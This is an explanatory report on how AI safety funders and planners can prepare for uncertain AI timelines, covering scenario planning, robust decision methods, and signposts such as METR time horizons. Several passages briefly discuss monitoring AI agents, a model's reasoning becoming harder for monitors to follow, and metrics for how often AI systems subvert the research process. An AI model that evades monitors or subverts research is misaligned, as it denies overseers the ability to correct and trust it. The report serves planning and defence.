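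People's forecasts don't suggest an extreme bet either. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and only 22 per cent said 2030 or earlier. They answered before METR's findings on the acceleration of AI research, so some would probably give earlier dates now.

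None of this shows how much of the work is meant for each outcome. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists grants by funder, and conference data sort papers by topic, but neither records when the work is expected to be useful. Topic is a poor substitute because interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help in either outcome and accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019. Ord's suspicion therefore remains plausible but unproven. Funders could test it with little effort by recording, for each grant, the year in which they expect useful results and how much value would remain if the threshold came first. They could then compare the totals with the share the formula gives. If more than 80 per cent of the money went to work that is useful only if the threshold comes early, the field would need a much higher p or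 a than in the example to justify it.

### Specialists in a diversified field

A field can prepare for both outcomes even if each organisation in it prepares for only one. Suppose ten organisations have six researchers each, and a useful project needs at least five. If every organisation puts three people on early arrival and three on a stall, none completes a useful project. If five organisations specialise in each outcome, the field completes five projects for early arrival and five for a stall. Specialising also lets people use the skills and contacts they already have. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests a portfolio of separate efforts rather than one strategy that has to suit both cases.

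Banking offers a close parallel. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes a model by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak in which making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous. Their paper, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, explains that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its risks, but when many banks spread them in similar ways, the same losses can bring them all down together. *Systemic Portfolio Diversification* presents a model with two banks and two assets, in which holding less similar portfolios makes a forced sale at one bank more likely but a costly sell-off across the system less likely.

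The parallel with banks is limited because banks can hold assets whose risks are largely unrelated, whereas the date of the threshold is the same for everyone. When organisations specialise in different outcomes, some are certain to prepare for the wrong one. Funders have to accept this in advance and judge organisations by the quality of their work. If funders close every organisation whose outcome has not happened by a certain year, the rest will learn to bet on the outcome most people expect.

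Specialisation protects the field only if funders make different bets, and several things make their bets similar. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 54 per cent of it, though Manifund warns that some money may be counted twice. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind, most of this funding could shift. Seemingly separate funders can also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

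Shared evidence has a similar effect. After a striking result, such as METR's, every funder may revise its forecast in the same week. Suppose work on early arrival needs 10 more units of funding to reach its best share, and twenty funders with 5 units each notice the gap. If they all respond, the work receives 100 units, ten times the shortfall, although each funder reasoned correctly. They can avoid this by telling one another what they plan to fund before they commit the money.

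Donors' wealth also depends on how fast AI progresses. Forethought notes that investments in leading AI companies have made the safety community fairly rich, and that an "AI winter", a long slump in progress and investment, could make those companies' valuations crash. Funding for work during a stall would then shrink just as the stall began, however well funders had divided their budgets. Donors who want to support later work can reduce that risk by selling some of their AI shares now, whenever they decide to spend the proceeds.

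## How do scenario planning and robust methods choose a plan?

Splitting a budget by formula requires at least a rough probability that key capabilities will arrive early. A board lacks one if its members' estimates range from 10 to 70 per cent, but it can still compare plans through scenario planning and robust decision making. With these methods, members look for the futures in which each plan would fail before agreeing on how likely those futures are.

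### How Shell prepared for an oil shock

Scenario planning became famous through the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how the method grew out of failed attempts. Shell ordinarily planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Around 1970 Wack, then at the French subsidiary, combined uncertainty about the supply of natural gas and about the French government's control of the oil market into a grid of four futures. The grid helped little with decisions because it led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

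Wack's team made progress when it began to separate real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences are still to come. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can tell that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week later.

The planners looked for such elements in the oil market by studying each exporting country. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, while the importing countries needed more oil every year. The planners concluded that a price shock was coming, though they couldn't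 tell when or how large it would be.

In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers six scenarios. In three, oil supply broke down around 1975. The other three assumed supply would somehow be sufficient, and the planners wrote them partly to show managers how much they would have to take on trust to believe this. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters who were happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident at a time when nobody had spare capacity.

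For the 1973 set, the planners treated the shock as certain and added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late. They considered both illusions, but included them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that didn't come. The delays matched the time Shell needed to bring a new facility into service (5 years) and to pay for it (15 years). A planner who is convinced that AI will soon cross a threshold can use a stall scenario the same way, by working out what the plan would cost and what would be left of it if the threshold were still 15 years off.

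### A grid for continual learning and computer use

To apply the method to AI, a planner first lists the forces that matter most and sets aside those whose direction is already clear. The planner then builds a few consistent futures from the remaining uncertainties and tests each plan against every future. If the two uncertainties are continual learning and reliable computer use, the planner gets four futures, each calling for different safety work.

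| | Continual learning arrives early | Continual learning stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable computer use arrives early | Agents work unwatched and change as they work. Retest them on fixed dates, inspect shared updates before distributing them, limit what each agent can reach, and keep earlier versions to restore. | Agents work unwatched, but the model in use is the one the company tested. Test it on long tasks before release, restrict its access to money and accounts, and keep logs that let auditors trace a failure. |
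| Reliable computer use stalls | Models change on the job, but people still check their actions. Keep memories in a form people can read, guard them against tampering, and retest for dangerous skills. | People supervise models that stay much the same. Use the time for doctorates, technical standards and slow research, and keep testing for other dangers, such as skill at hacking. |

Two common safeguards are testing before release and human approval of important actions. Testing fails in the left-hand column, where models change after release. Human approval is enough only if people check each action, which becomes unlikely in the top row because a person who has approved 500 correct actions in a row will probably stop reading them. A company that uses both safeguards is covered in three of the four futures. In the top-left one, where both capabilities arrive early, neither safeguard works,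 and the company needs measures it may not have begun to build.

That future may also be more likely than it looks. Suppose each capability has a 30 per cent chance of arriving early. If the two are independent, there is a 9 per cent chance that both do and a 42 per cent chance that exactly one does. But AI that speeds up AI research could bring both at once. If the link is strong, those chances might be 24 and 12 per cent, which would make the future with no working safeguard nearly three times as likely and the mixed futures much less important.

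Wack's experience in France suggests that a planner who stops after drawing the grid will have four conflicting lists, one for each future, and no decision. The next step is to ask what is already settled. Agents already keep notes between sessions, and the best finish some long computer tasks, so retesting and limits on access are useful now, whichever future comes. A team that can test for either capability has work to do in all four futures. A doctoral programme is much harder to justify unless at least one capability stalls.

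### Testing plans across many futures

Four scenarios are few enough to remember but leave out most of what could happen. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed robust decision making, a method that uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

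The analyst first sorts the problem into four parts. Levers are the actions a planner can take, such as hiring evaluators. Uncertainties are factors outside the planner's control, such as the year a key capability arrives. Measures are the standards for judging results, such as harm prevented and money spent, and relationships are the rules that connect the other three parts. The analyst then proposes a plan, tests it in all the futures, looks for those in which it does badly, and revises it. The analyst repeats these steps until the remaining failures are few or too expensive to fix.

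Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They first tried policies fixed in advance, from "Stay the Course" to "Crash Effort", and found none was robust. They then tried plans with milestones, looked for the future in which each did worst, and arrived at one called "Safety Valve". It sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to meet them, but only within a cost limit. It did well across a wide range of futures under four ideas of what makes a future desirable. RAND colleagues playing interested parties then invented surprises to try to make it fail. The study was meant to demonstrate the method rather than recommend an environmental policy.

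A small version for AI safety can be worked out by hand. Suppose AI systems cross the threshold at the end of one of the next 14 years, and planners get no warning, one year's warning or two years' warning. That makes 14 × 3 = 42 futures. A plan passes if its safety measure is ready by the crossing and it has cost no more than 40. The assumptions are invented:

- A full programme takes two years to become ready and costs 5 a year until the crossing.
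- A core team takes a year to hire and costs 1 a year. After a warning it needs one year and a further 10 to expand.
- A planner who waits spends nothing until a warning comes, then needs two years and 20 to build the measure.

| Plan | Futures passed, out of 42 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 21 | Year 1 (too late) and years 9 to 14 (too expensive) |
| Core team | 26 | Year 1, and every later year without warning |
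| Wait for a warning | 13 | Year 1, and every later year with less than two years' warning |
| Revised: full programme for four years, then core team | 29 | Year 1, and years 5 to 14 without warning |

The full programme fails late, when its costs have built up, and the core team fails when no warning comes. The revised plan therefore pays for full protection in the first four years and then shrinks to a core team unless a warning has arrived. In the most expensive future where this plan passes, it costs 4 × 5 + 10 × 1 + 10 = 40, which is exactly the limit.

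The plan still fails in 13 futures, ten of them because of a lack of warning after year 4. More staff at the start would not help in those ten, but better ways of detecting an approaching threshold would, so the planner's next revision should probably move some money to detection.

The count of futures in which a plan passes gives a crossing in year 3 the same weight as one in year 13. Few people consider these equally likely, so a pass in 29 of 42 futures is not a 69 per cent chance of success.

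### Three rules and three different plans

The invented payoffs used earlier to value waiting also show how much the choice of plan depends on the planner's decision rule when the odds are unknown. The simplest rule treats the outcomes as equally likely and picks the plan with the highest average payoff. Maximin picks the plan with the best worst payoff. A plan's regret in an outcome is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any plan achieves in that outcome, and minimax regret picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

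| Plan | Early arrival | Stall | Average | Worst payoff | Regret if early | Regret if stall | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 20 | −6 | 7 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Core team | 15 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Wait, then rush | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Each rule leads to a different plan. Equal odds favour the full programme, maximin favours waiting, and minimax regret favours the core team, whose regret is at most 5.

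Maximin is the most cautious of the three, yet it leads to doing nothing about a possible catastrophe. This happens because the payoffs count only what each plan adds, so the worst outcome in the table is wasting money in a stall, which waiting avoids.

Early arrival may be terrible whatever the planner does. Suppose it brings a loss of 100 under every plan, before counting the plan's benefits. The payoffs for early arrival become −80 for the full programme, −85 for the core team and −97 for waiting. Each is now its plan's worst payoff, so maximin switches to the full programme. Maximin picks waiting if the loss is below 6, the core team if it is between 6 and 21, and the full programme if it is above 21.

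Minimax regret still picks the core team, because regret compares plans only within the same outcome. The extra loss lowers every payoff in the early-arrival column by 100, so the regrets stay at 0, 5 and 17. The ranking by expected value also stays the same, because every plan loses 100p, where p is the chance of early arrival.

Maximin compares payoffs across outcomes, so its choice can depend on losses the planner can't prevent. With those losses included, it would also reject waiting in favor of a plan that cuts the loss in early arrival from 97 to 96 but wastes 50 in a stall. Few funders would accept that trade unless they thought early arrival almost certain. Maximin is therefore a poor guide to safety budgets, whichever way the planner counts the loss.

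A defect of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan wins. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that yields 23 in early arrival and −20 in a stall. Its largest regret is 20, so it loses under this rule. But it raises the best payoff in early arrival from 20 to 23, which raises the core team's largest regret from 5 to 8. The full programme's largest regret stays at 6, so the full programme now wins. A committee that uses this rule should agree on the list of serious plans before anyone calculates regrets.

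In practice the rules may disagree less often. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated government capabilities against a set of AI crisis scenarios, then ranked the capabilities under five rules. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception, a rule that counted only decisive measures, put containing a deployed system first. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so it shows only that such agreement is possible. When the rules agree, a planner can act without first resolving disagreements over attitudes to risk.

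### Which published AI scenarios include a stall?

Several groups have published futures for AI up to about 2030. They differ most in the slowest progress they consider.

| Exercise | Futures described | Slowest progress considered |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One detailed path | None: progress is very fast throughout |
| Sarma and colleagues | Three schools of forecasters | A long stagnation, mentioned but not developed |
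| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios | A slowdown after 2028, well above the level of 2026 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four scenarios and eight variants | A plateau at about the level of 2025 |

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows one path from the AI of that time to systems that automate AI research. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that larger versions of today's systems will be enough. The detail lets readers check dated claims against events and see what a planner would face in a given month. But a long chain of events is unlikely to happen exactly as written. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved from about 2027 to about 2030.

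Preparing for one scenario can also leave planners unprepared for a similar one. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

The review by Sarma and colleagues examines forecasts rather than presenting a set of scenarios. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff directed, checked and revised it. The review sorts forecasters into those who expect scale to be enough, those who expect that researchers will need new methods, and those who expect the economy to change slowly even if AI doesn't. It advises officials to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and neglected, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. A stall meets all three conditions for someone who runs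 a safety programme, but Sarma and colleagues state that they do not develop a stall scenario in detail.

It also argues that planning for the harder case often produces tools that work in easier ones. That is true of an evaluation team but not of a one-year project on today's models, which may leave little of use to someone working in 2038.

The British government used the most elaborate method to build its scenarios. For the original 2023 set, officials and more than 70 experts chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rewrote the set around six uncertainties, including capability, security and the effect on jobs. It gives no probabilities and assumes no new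 action by the British government, so that officials can test their policies against each future.

In "Slow Burn", the slowest of the five scenarios, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good data run short. AI systems navigate familiar apps and websites well but still need occasional human help, and they retain little of what they learn after release. A market correction in 2028 leads to cuts that hold back safety research. In the scenario's outlook beyond 2030, slow progress could leave institutions more likely to be surprised by a later breakthrough. Safety planners should take this combination seriously because they would have more time but less money and a false sense of security. The scenario describes a slowdown rather than a full stall, since its AI is still far more capable than that of 2026.

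In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) combined published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends into four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judged that the evidence could not rule out any of the four and gave no probabilities. In "Progress Stalls", existing methods reach fundamental limits after 2025, nobody finds a replacement, and companies keep deploying and adapting the AI they already have. AI still does in minutes some tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking.

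That scenario's starting date is already outdated. Its evidence ended in October 2025, and scores on tests of computer use have risen sharply since then. Progress could still stall at a higher level, so a planner who uses the scenario should raise its plateau to reflect the newer scores.

"Progress Continues" may be more useful here. In it, AI completes digital work that would take a professional a month but still lacks proper continual learning. This is the top-right cell of the grid, where reliable computer use arrives and continual learning stalls. So general progress can be rapid while one of the two capabilities remains out of reach, which a scale from slow to fast doesn't show.

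All these exercises concentrate on the period to about 2030, which is only four years away, so funders can't use them to compare a five-year stall with a fifteen-year one. The choice between a short research grant and a doctoral programme depends on the length of the stall. Funders who want to test a plan against a long stall will have to write that scenario themselves.

### Does scenario work improve decisions?

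Shell is the usual example of successful scenario planning. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says its decision-makers were mentally prepared for the 1973 oil crisis because they had already imagined it. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell also sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war.

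Wack's own account is more modest. Managers appeared to like the 1972 presentations, but months later no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. The 1973 set did better, but the embargo that October persuaded those who still had doubts. Shell also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and its planners concluded that those governments would react only after the event.

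This is weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Most of it comes from Shell and the man who ran the programme, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without it. Some of the credit may also belong to the study of exporters' interests, which would have pointed to higher prices even without scenarios. Other companies seem to have done worse. The business magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's method was never really about prediction. If so, neither a missed date nor the oil shock shows whether the method works.

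The AI exercises have no better record so far. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to test policies, which shows there is demand for the scenarios but not that they improved policy. Mengesha and colleagues think AI scenarios remain underused because nobody turns them into a list of things a government must be able to do.

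The presentation of scenarios probably matters too. Wack's second article of 1985 opens with a futurist who had just presented six scenarios. Wack called them beautifully written but "impenetrable", and thought the 1972 set of six had also been far too many. A funder could make a scenario exercise more useful by ending it with a decision, such as which grant to enlarge, and recording what it would have decided without the exercise. After a few years, the funder would have some evidence of its own about whether these exercises change its decisions.

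### Should a planner ignore the odds?

Bayesians, who reason with probabilities, object that rules such as minimax regret ignore useful information. In the payoff table, minimax regret picks the core team whether the chance of early arrival is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. At 1 per cent, the core team's expected value is −2.8, while that of waiting is slightly above zero. At 99 per cent, the core team's expected value is 14.8, while the full programme's is 19.7. A planner who has read METR's findings on the speed of AI research knows something about p, and ignoring that knowledge will sometimes lead to an avoidable mistake.

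Choosing a plan without stating probabilities still implies some. A planner who chooses the core team is acting as if p lay between 20 and 37.5 per cent, the range in which that plan has the highest expected value. Counting futures also implies probabilities. The 42-future example counts crossings in years 2 to 4 and in years 12 to 14 equally, whereas the earlier model with an easy and a hard case gives them chances of 30 and 4 per cent. The revised plan passes only three more futures than the core team, but those are unwarned crossings in years 2 to 4, so the improvement is worth more than the count suggests.

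Lempert and colleagues reply that people facing deep uncertainty often cannot agree on the probabilities, and that a plan tuned to the best guess may fail when the guess is wrong. Their method returns to probabilities at the end, once the analyst has found the few futures in which the best plan fails. Decision-makers can then ask whether those futures are likely enough to guard against, which is easier to debate than a complete forecast. Mengesha and colleagues also leave their scenarios unweighted, but note that a government can add weights later without repeating the ratings.

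The two sides can compromise by using a range of probabilities, such as the board members' estimates, which run from 10 to 70 per cent. For each plan, the table shows how far its expected value falls below that of the best plan at the same probability.

| Plan | Shortfall if p is 10% | Shortfall if p is 70% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Core team | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
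| Wait, then rush | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The core team is the safest choice for this board because it is at most 2.6 worse than the best plan under any member's estimate. The best plan changes at 20 and 37.5 per cent, so the board should spend its time on evidence that could move a member's estimate across one of those thresholds, and not on other disagreements about the odds.

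## What should trigger a change of plan?

A board that knows the odds at which its plan should change can also decide in advance what evidence would justify the change. A signpost is something observable, such as a test score, that shifts the odds between outcomes. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which the planner takes an action chosen beforehand. London's flood planners, who also face long lead times and uncertain timing, have used both for over a decade.

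### How London plans for a rising sea

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for adapting plans as conditions change. The planner defines success, such as a century without floods, and then works out when each possible action would stop being good enough. That point is the action's "adaptation tipping point", and the date it arrives is the "sell-by date", which comes sooner if the sea rises faster. A rough range for that date is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

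The planner then joins actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one no longer meets the plan's goals. A diagram of the pathways looks like a metro map, with stations where the planner can switch from one pathway to another. The finished plan lists the first actions to take, the preparations needed now to keep later pathways open, and the signposts and triggers to watch.

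The flood plan for the Thames Estuary, which protects 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property, ties changes in its defences to measured indicators. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of 2.7 metres. The agency, which leads the plan, tracks ten indicators, including how often it closes the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. The walls upstream have to be raised before closures reach a set yearly average, so that the agency can let more high tides through. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) puts the limit at 70 closures a year, while a fact sheet from Climate London (2021) puts it at 50.

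Ramsbottom and Reeder also explain how to set the date for a decision. Engineers forecast when an indicator will reach its threshold, then subtract the time they need for planning and construction. They move the date earlier because the indicator may rise faster than forecast.

Noticing a change and acting on it also takes time, called the detection delay. A signpost therefore has to reach its trigger value before the threshold is crossed, by at least the lead time plus the detection delay. The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years, so its detection delay can last up to five years. That is tolerable for a barrier that will last for decades, but not for a fast-moving technology.

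Lead times can be wrong too, and monitoring sea level alone would not reveal the error. A replacement or upgrade for the Thames Barrier has to be working by 2070. In its 2023 review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing between the options from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The original barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build, and a decision in 2050 would have left only 20. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also raises the planning time for walls downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

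Keeping the pathways open also requires resources. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, and the agency needs rights to the land for all of them until it chooses one.

An AI company can base its triggers on the points at which its own safeguards stop being adequate. In the earlier example, a model scores 42 out of 100 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the company's limit is 50. Testing before release stops being adequate once the model can gain more than 8 points from experience, which is 14 per cent of the remaining 58. The next action on the pathway is regular retesting during use. If that takes months to set up, the company needs a lower trigger, perhaps a gain of 7 per cent.

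There is little evidence that such plans work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues tried theirs on a simplified version of a Dutch water problem and accept that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. The estuary is also easier to plan for than AI, because sea level is a physical quantity with long records, and it rises slowly.

### What a signpost is worth

Suppose the chance of early arrival is 30 per cent, and a signpost raises an alarm before 80 per cent of early arrivals but also in 20 per cent of stalls. Out of 100 such cases, 30 would be early arrivals, 24 with an alarm, and 70 would be stalls, 14 with a false alarm. After an alarm, the chance of early arrival is 24 out of 38, or 63 per cent. Without an alarm, it is 6 out of 62, or 10 per cent.

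Both figures lie outside the range in which the core team is best, 20 to 37.5 per cent. The planner should start the full programme after an alarm (20 in early arrival, −6 in a stall) and otherwise wait (3 and 0). The expected value is

0.24 × 20 + 0.14 × (−6) + 0.06 × 3 + 0.56 × 0 = 4.14

The best plan without a signpost was the core team, at 2.4, so the signpost is worth up to 1.74. The table shows how quickly that value falls as the signpost becomes less accurate.

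| Early arrivals with an alarm | Stalls with a false alarm | Chance of early arrival after an alarm | Chance without an alarm | Value of the signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% | 1.74 |
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% | 0.33 |

These values assume that a full programme started after the alarm works as well as one started today. If the alarm always comes too late, the signpost is worth nothing, and the planner should hire the core team now. Suppose instead that only some alarms come late, and that a programme started after a late alarm achieves only 3, like any other rushed programme. Relying on the signpost is then better than hiring the core team only if at least 57 per cent of true alarms come in time. A planner comparing two signposts should therefore often prefer the earlier one, even if it raises more false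 alarms.

### Triggers at AI companies

AI companies' safety policies contain their own triggers, called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, the company takes stated measures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a commitment fixes who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when they will need to act.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), compares three ways companies could set the "if": by compute, risk or capability. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations. Developers know this figure early, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as American aviation rules do by allowing at most one catastrophic failure in a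 billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate risks from AI reliably enough for that, and a company facing such a limit would have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those.

One recent trigger was OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's policy. Without its production safeguards, the model could exploit previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended web browsers. One OpenAI evaluation used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, which Astra was unlikely to have seen in training. Astra succeeded in 39.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra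 also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

OpenAI released the model anyway, with more safeguards. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Astra refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Strengthening the protections it had already built for GPT-5.6 Sol probably shortened OpenAI's lead time a good deal. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions within weeks for people who defend computer systems.

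The commitment produced a response, but a funder or government that expected the "Critical" threshold to keep such a model off the market would have been wrong. A company's trigger sets off only the company's own measures, so others who want something to happen at that point have to tie their own actions to it. OpenAI used outside experts for some tests, but it decided for itself that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient.

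One of those safeguards, monitoring a model's written reasoning, may not stay reliable for long. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra solves problems in fewer written steps. The company could set a trigger for this as well, such as a fall in the share of planted misbehaviour that its monitors catch.

### Time horizons

The best-known signpost for AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

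A steady doubling time lets a planner calculate a trigger value:

trigger value = threshold value ÷ 2^((lead time + detection delay) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a planner thinks risks will change sharply at a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The safety measure takes 12 months to prepare, and noticing the trigger and approving the measure take another 2.4. The horizon doubles four times in those 14.4 months, so the trigger value is 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours. Public models have already passed it. At the current rate they would reach 160 hours in about nine months, so this planner is too late for the full measure and needs a faster one. Reviewing the plan once a year would also be too infrequent, because the horizon grows tenfold in that time.

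The calculation can tolerate some error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that much in about four months, so a cautious planner should act four months sooner.

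A bigger problem is that success on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would amount to a delay of about 18 months, but Naam finds that it is growing. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the internal figures may partly reflect habit. Even so, a planner whose threshold concerns unsupervised office work should not rely on METR's figure alone.

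METR is also running short of tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ten months later, the best models could do about half of the tasks that take three working days. To estimate a horizon, evaluators need some tasks that models fail and some that they complete, and they need people to attempt the long tasks. No person succeeded at some tasks, so METR had to estimate how long those would take a person. Horizon estimates are therefore becoming less certain as the decisions that depend on them become more urgent.

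The share of long tasks that an agent completes in full is a closer measure of reliable computer use than a 50 per cent time horizon, which describes an agent that fails half the time. The trigger on that share has to be fairly low because a small gain per checkpoint can double full completion. A trigger at 80 per cent might give almost no warning.

### Learning scores and automated research

For continual learning, the natural measure to watch is the normalised gain, the share of the points a model first missed that it gains through experience. This measure becomes less reliable as models improve. If random variation shifts the measured improvement by 2 points out of 100, the normalised gain changes by about 3 percentage points for a model that starts at 40, but by 20 for one that starts at 90. A trigger set at 25 per cent could then be reached by chance. Planners should require the same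 result on several series of tasks, and should ask for new tasks once models score well without practice.

Testing delays are another difficulty. The published results from Continual Learning Bench cover models several releases behind the current ones. Epoch AI's board game is more up to date, but it measures learning in only one game.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a broader list of eight indicators, including continual learning after deployment. They track progress against limitations that AI may have to overcome to match general human ability. Watching eight limitations is safer than watching one, but a system may still work around them, as coding agents did in December 2025. Each indicator should therefore be paired with a measure of finished work.

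Automated AI research could bring either capability forward. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics of how far companies have automated research and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, how researchers spend their time, what permissions AI systems have, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Companies could report headcount and spending fairly easily. Checking afterwards how many AI errors human reviewers missed would take the most work.

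Chan and colleagues advise reading the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. A rise in both the number of high-stakes decisions AI makes and the defects in its work is more worrying than a rise in either alone. Two independent alarms as accurate as the one in the example would raise the chance of early arrival from 30 to 87 per cent. But real metrics are seldom independent. One new model can move several in the same week, and the planner should then count them as little more than one alarm.

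*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), ranks research tasks in levels, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that evidence of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

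METR has begun to test more advanced abilities by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The first AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff would use might make a good trigger for changing the plan, because it would show judgement as well as coding skill.

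Even good data may not settle an argument. At the July 2025 workshop, people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. For example, some saw AI's trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while others saw it as a software fault that better tools would soon fix. AI scores on short computer tasks have since passed the human level, which favours the second view, although long tasks remain difficult.

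In the worked example, an alarm is four times as likely before an early arrival as in a stall, so it multiplies the odds of early arrival by four. Someone who thinks the alarm is equally likely in both cases stays at 30 per cent. Board members should therefore write down both likelihoods before the result comes in. If they can't agree that a signpost would distinguish the outcomes, they need a different one.

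### How triggers fail

Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it can't trigger another change of plan. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the next model can't score higher. Astra's predecessor had already scored 78.5 per cent, which made the improvement look modest, but the test with recent vulnerabilities showed a sevenfold increase. Evaluators can delay the problem by updating the tasks every few months, and planners can choose a replacement test before models reach the maximum score on the current one.

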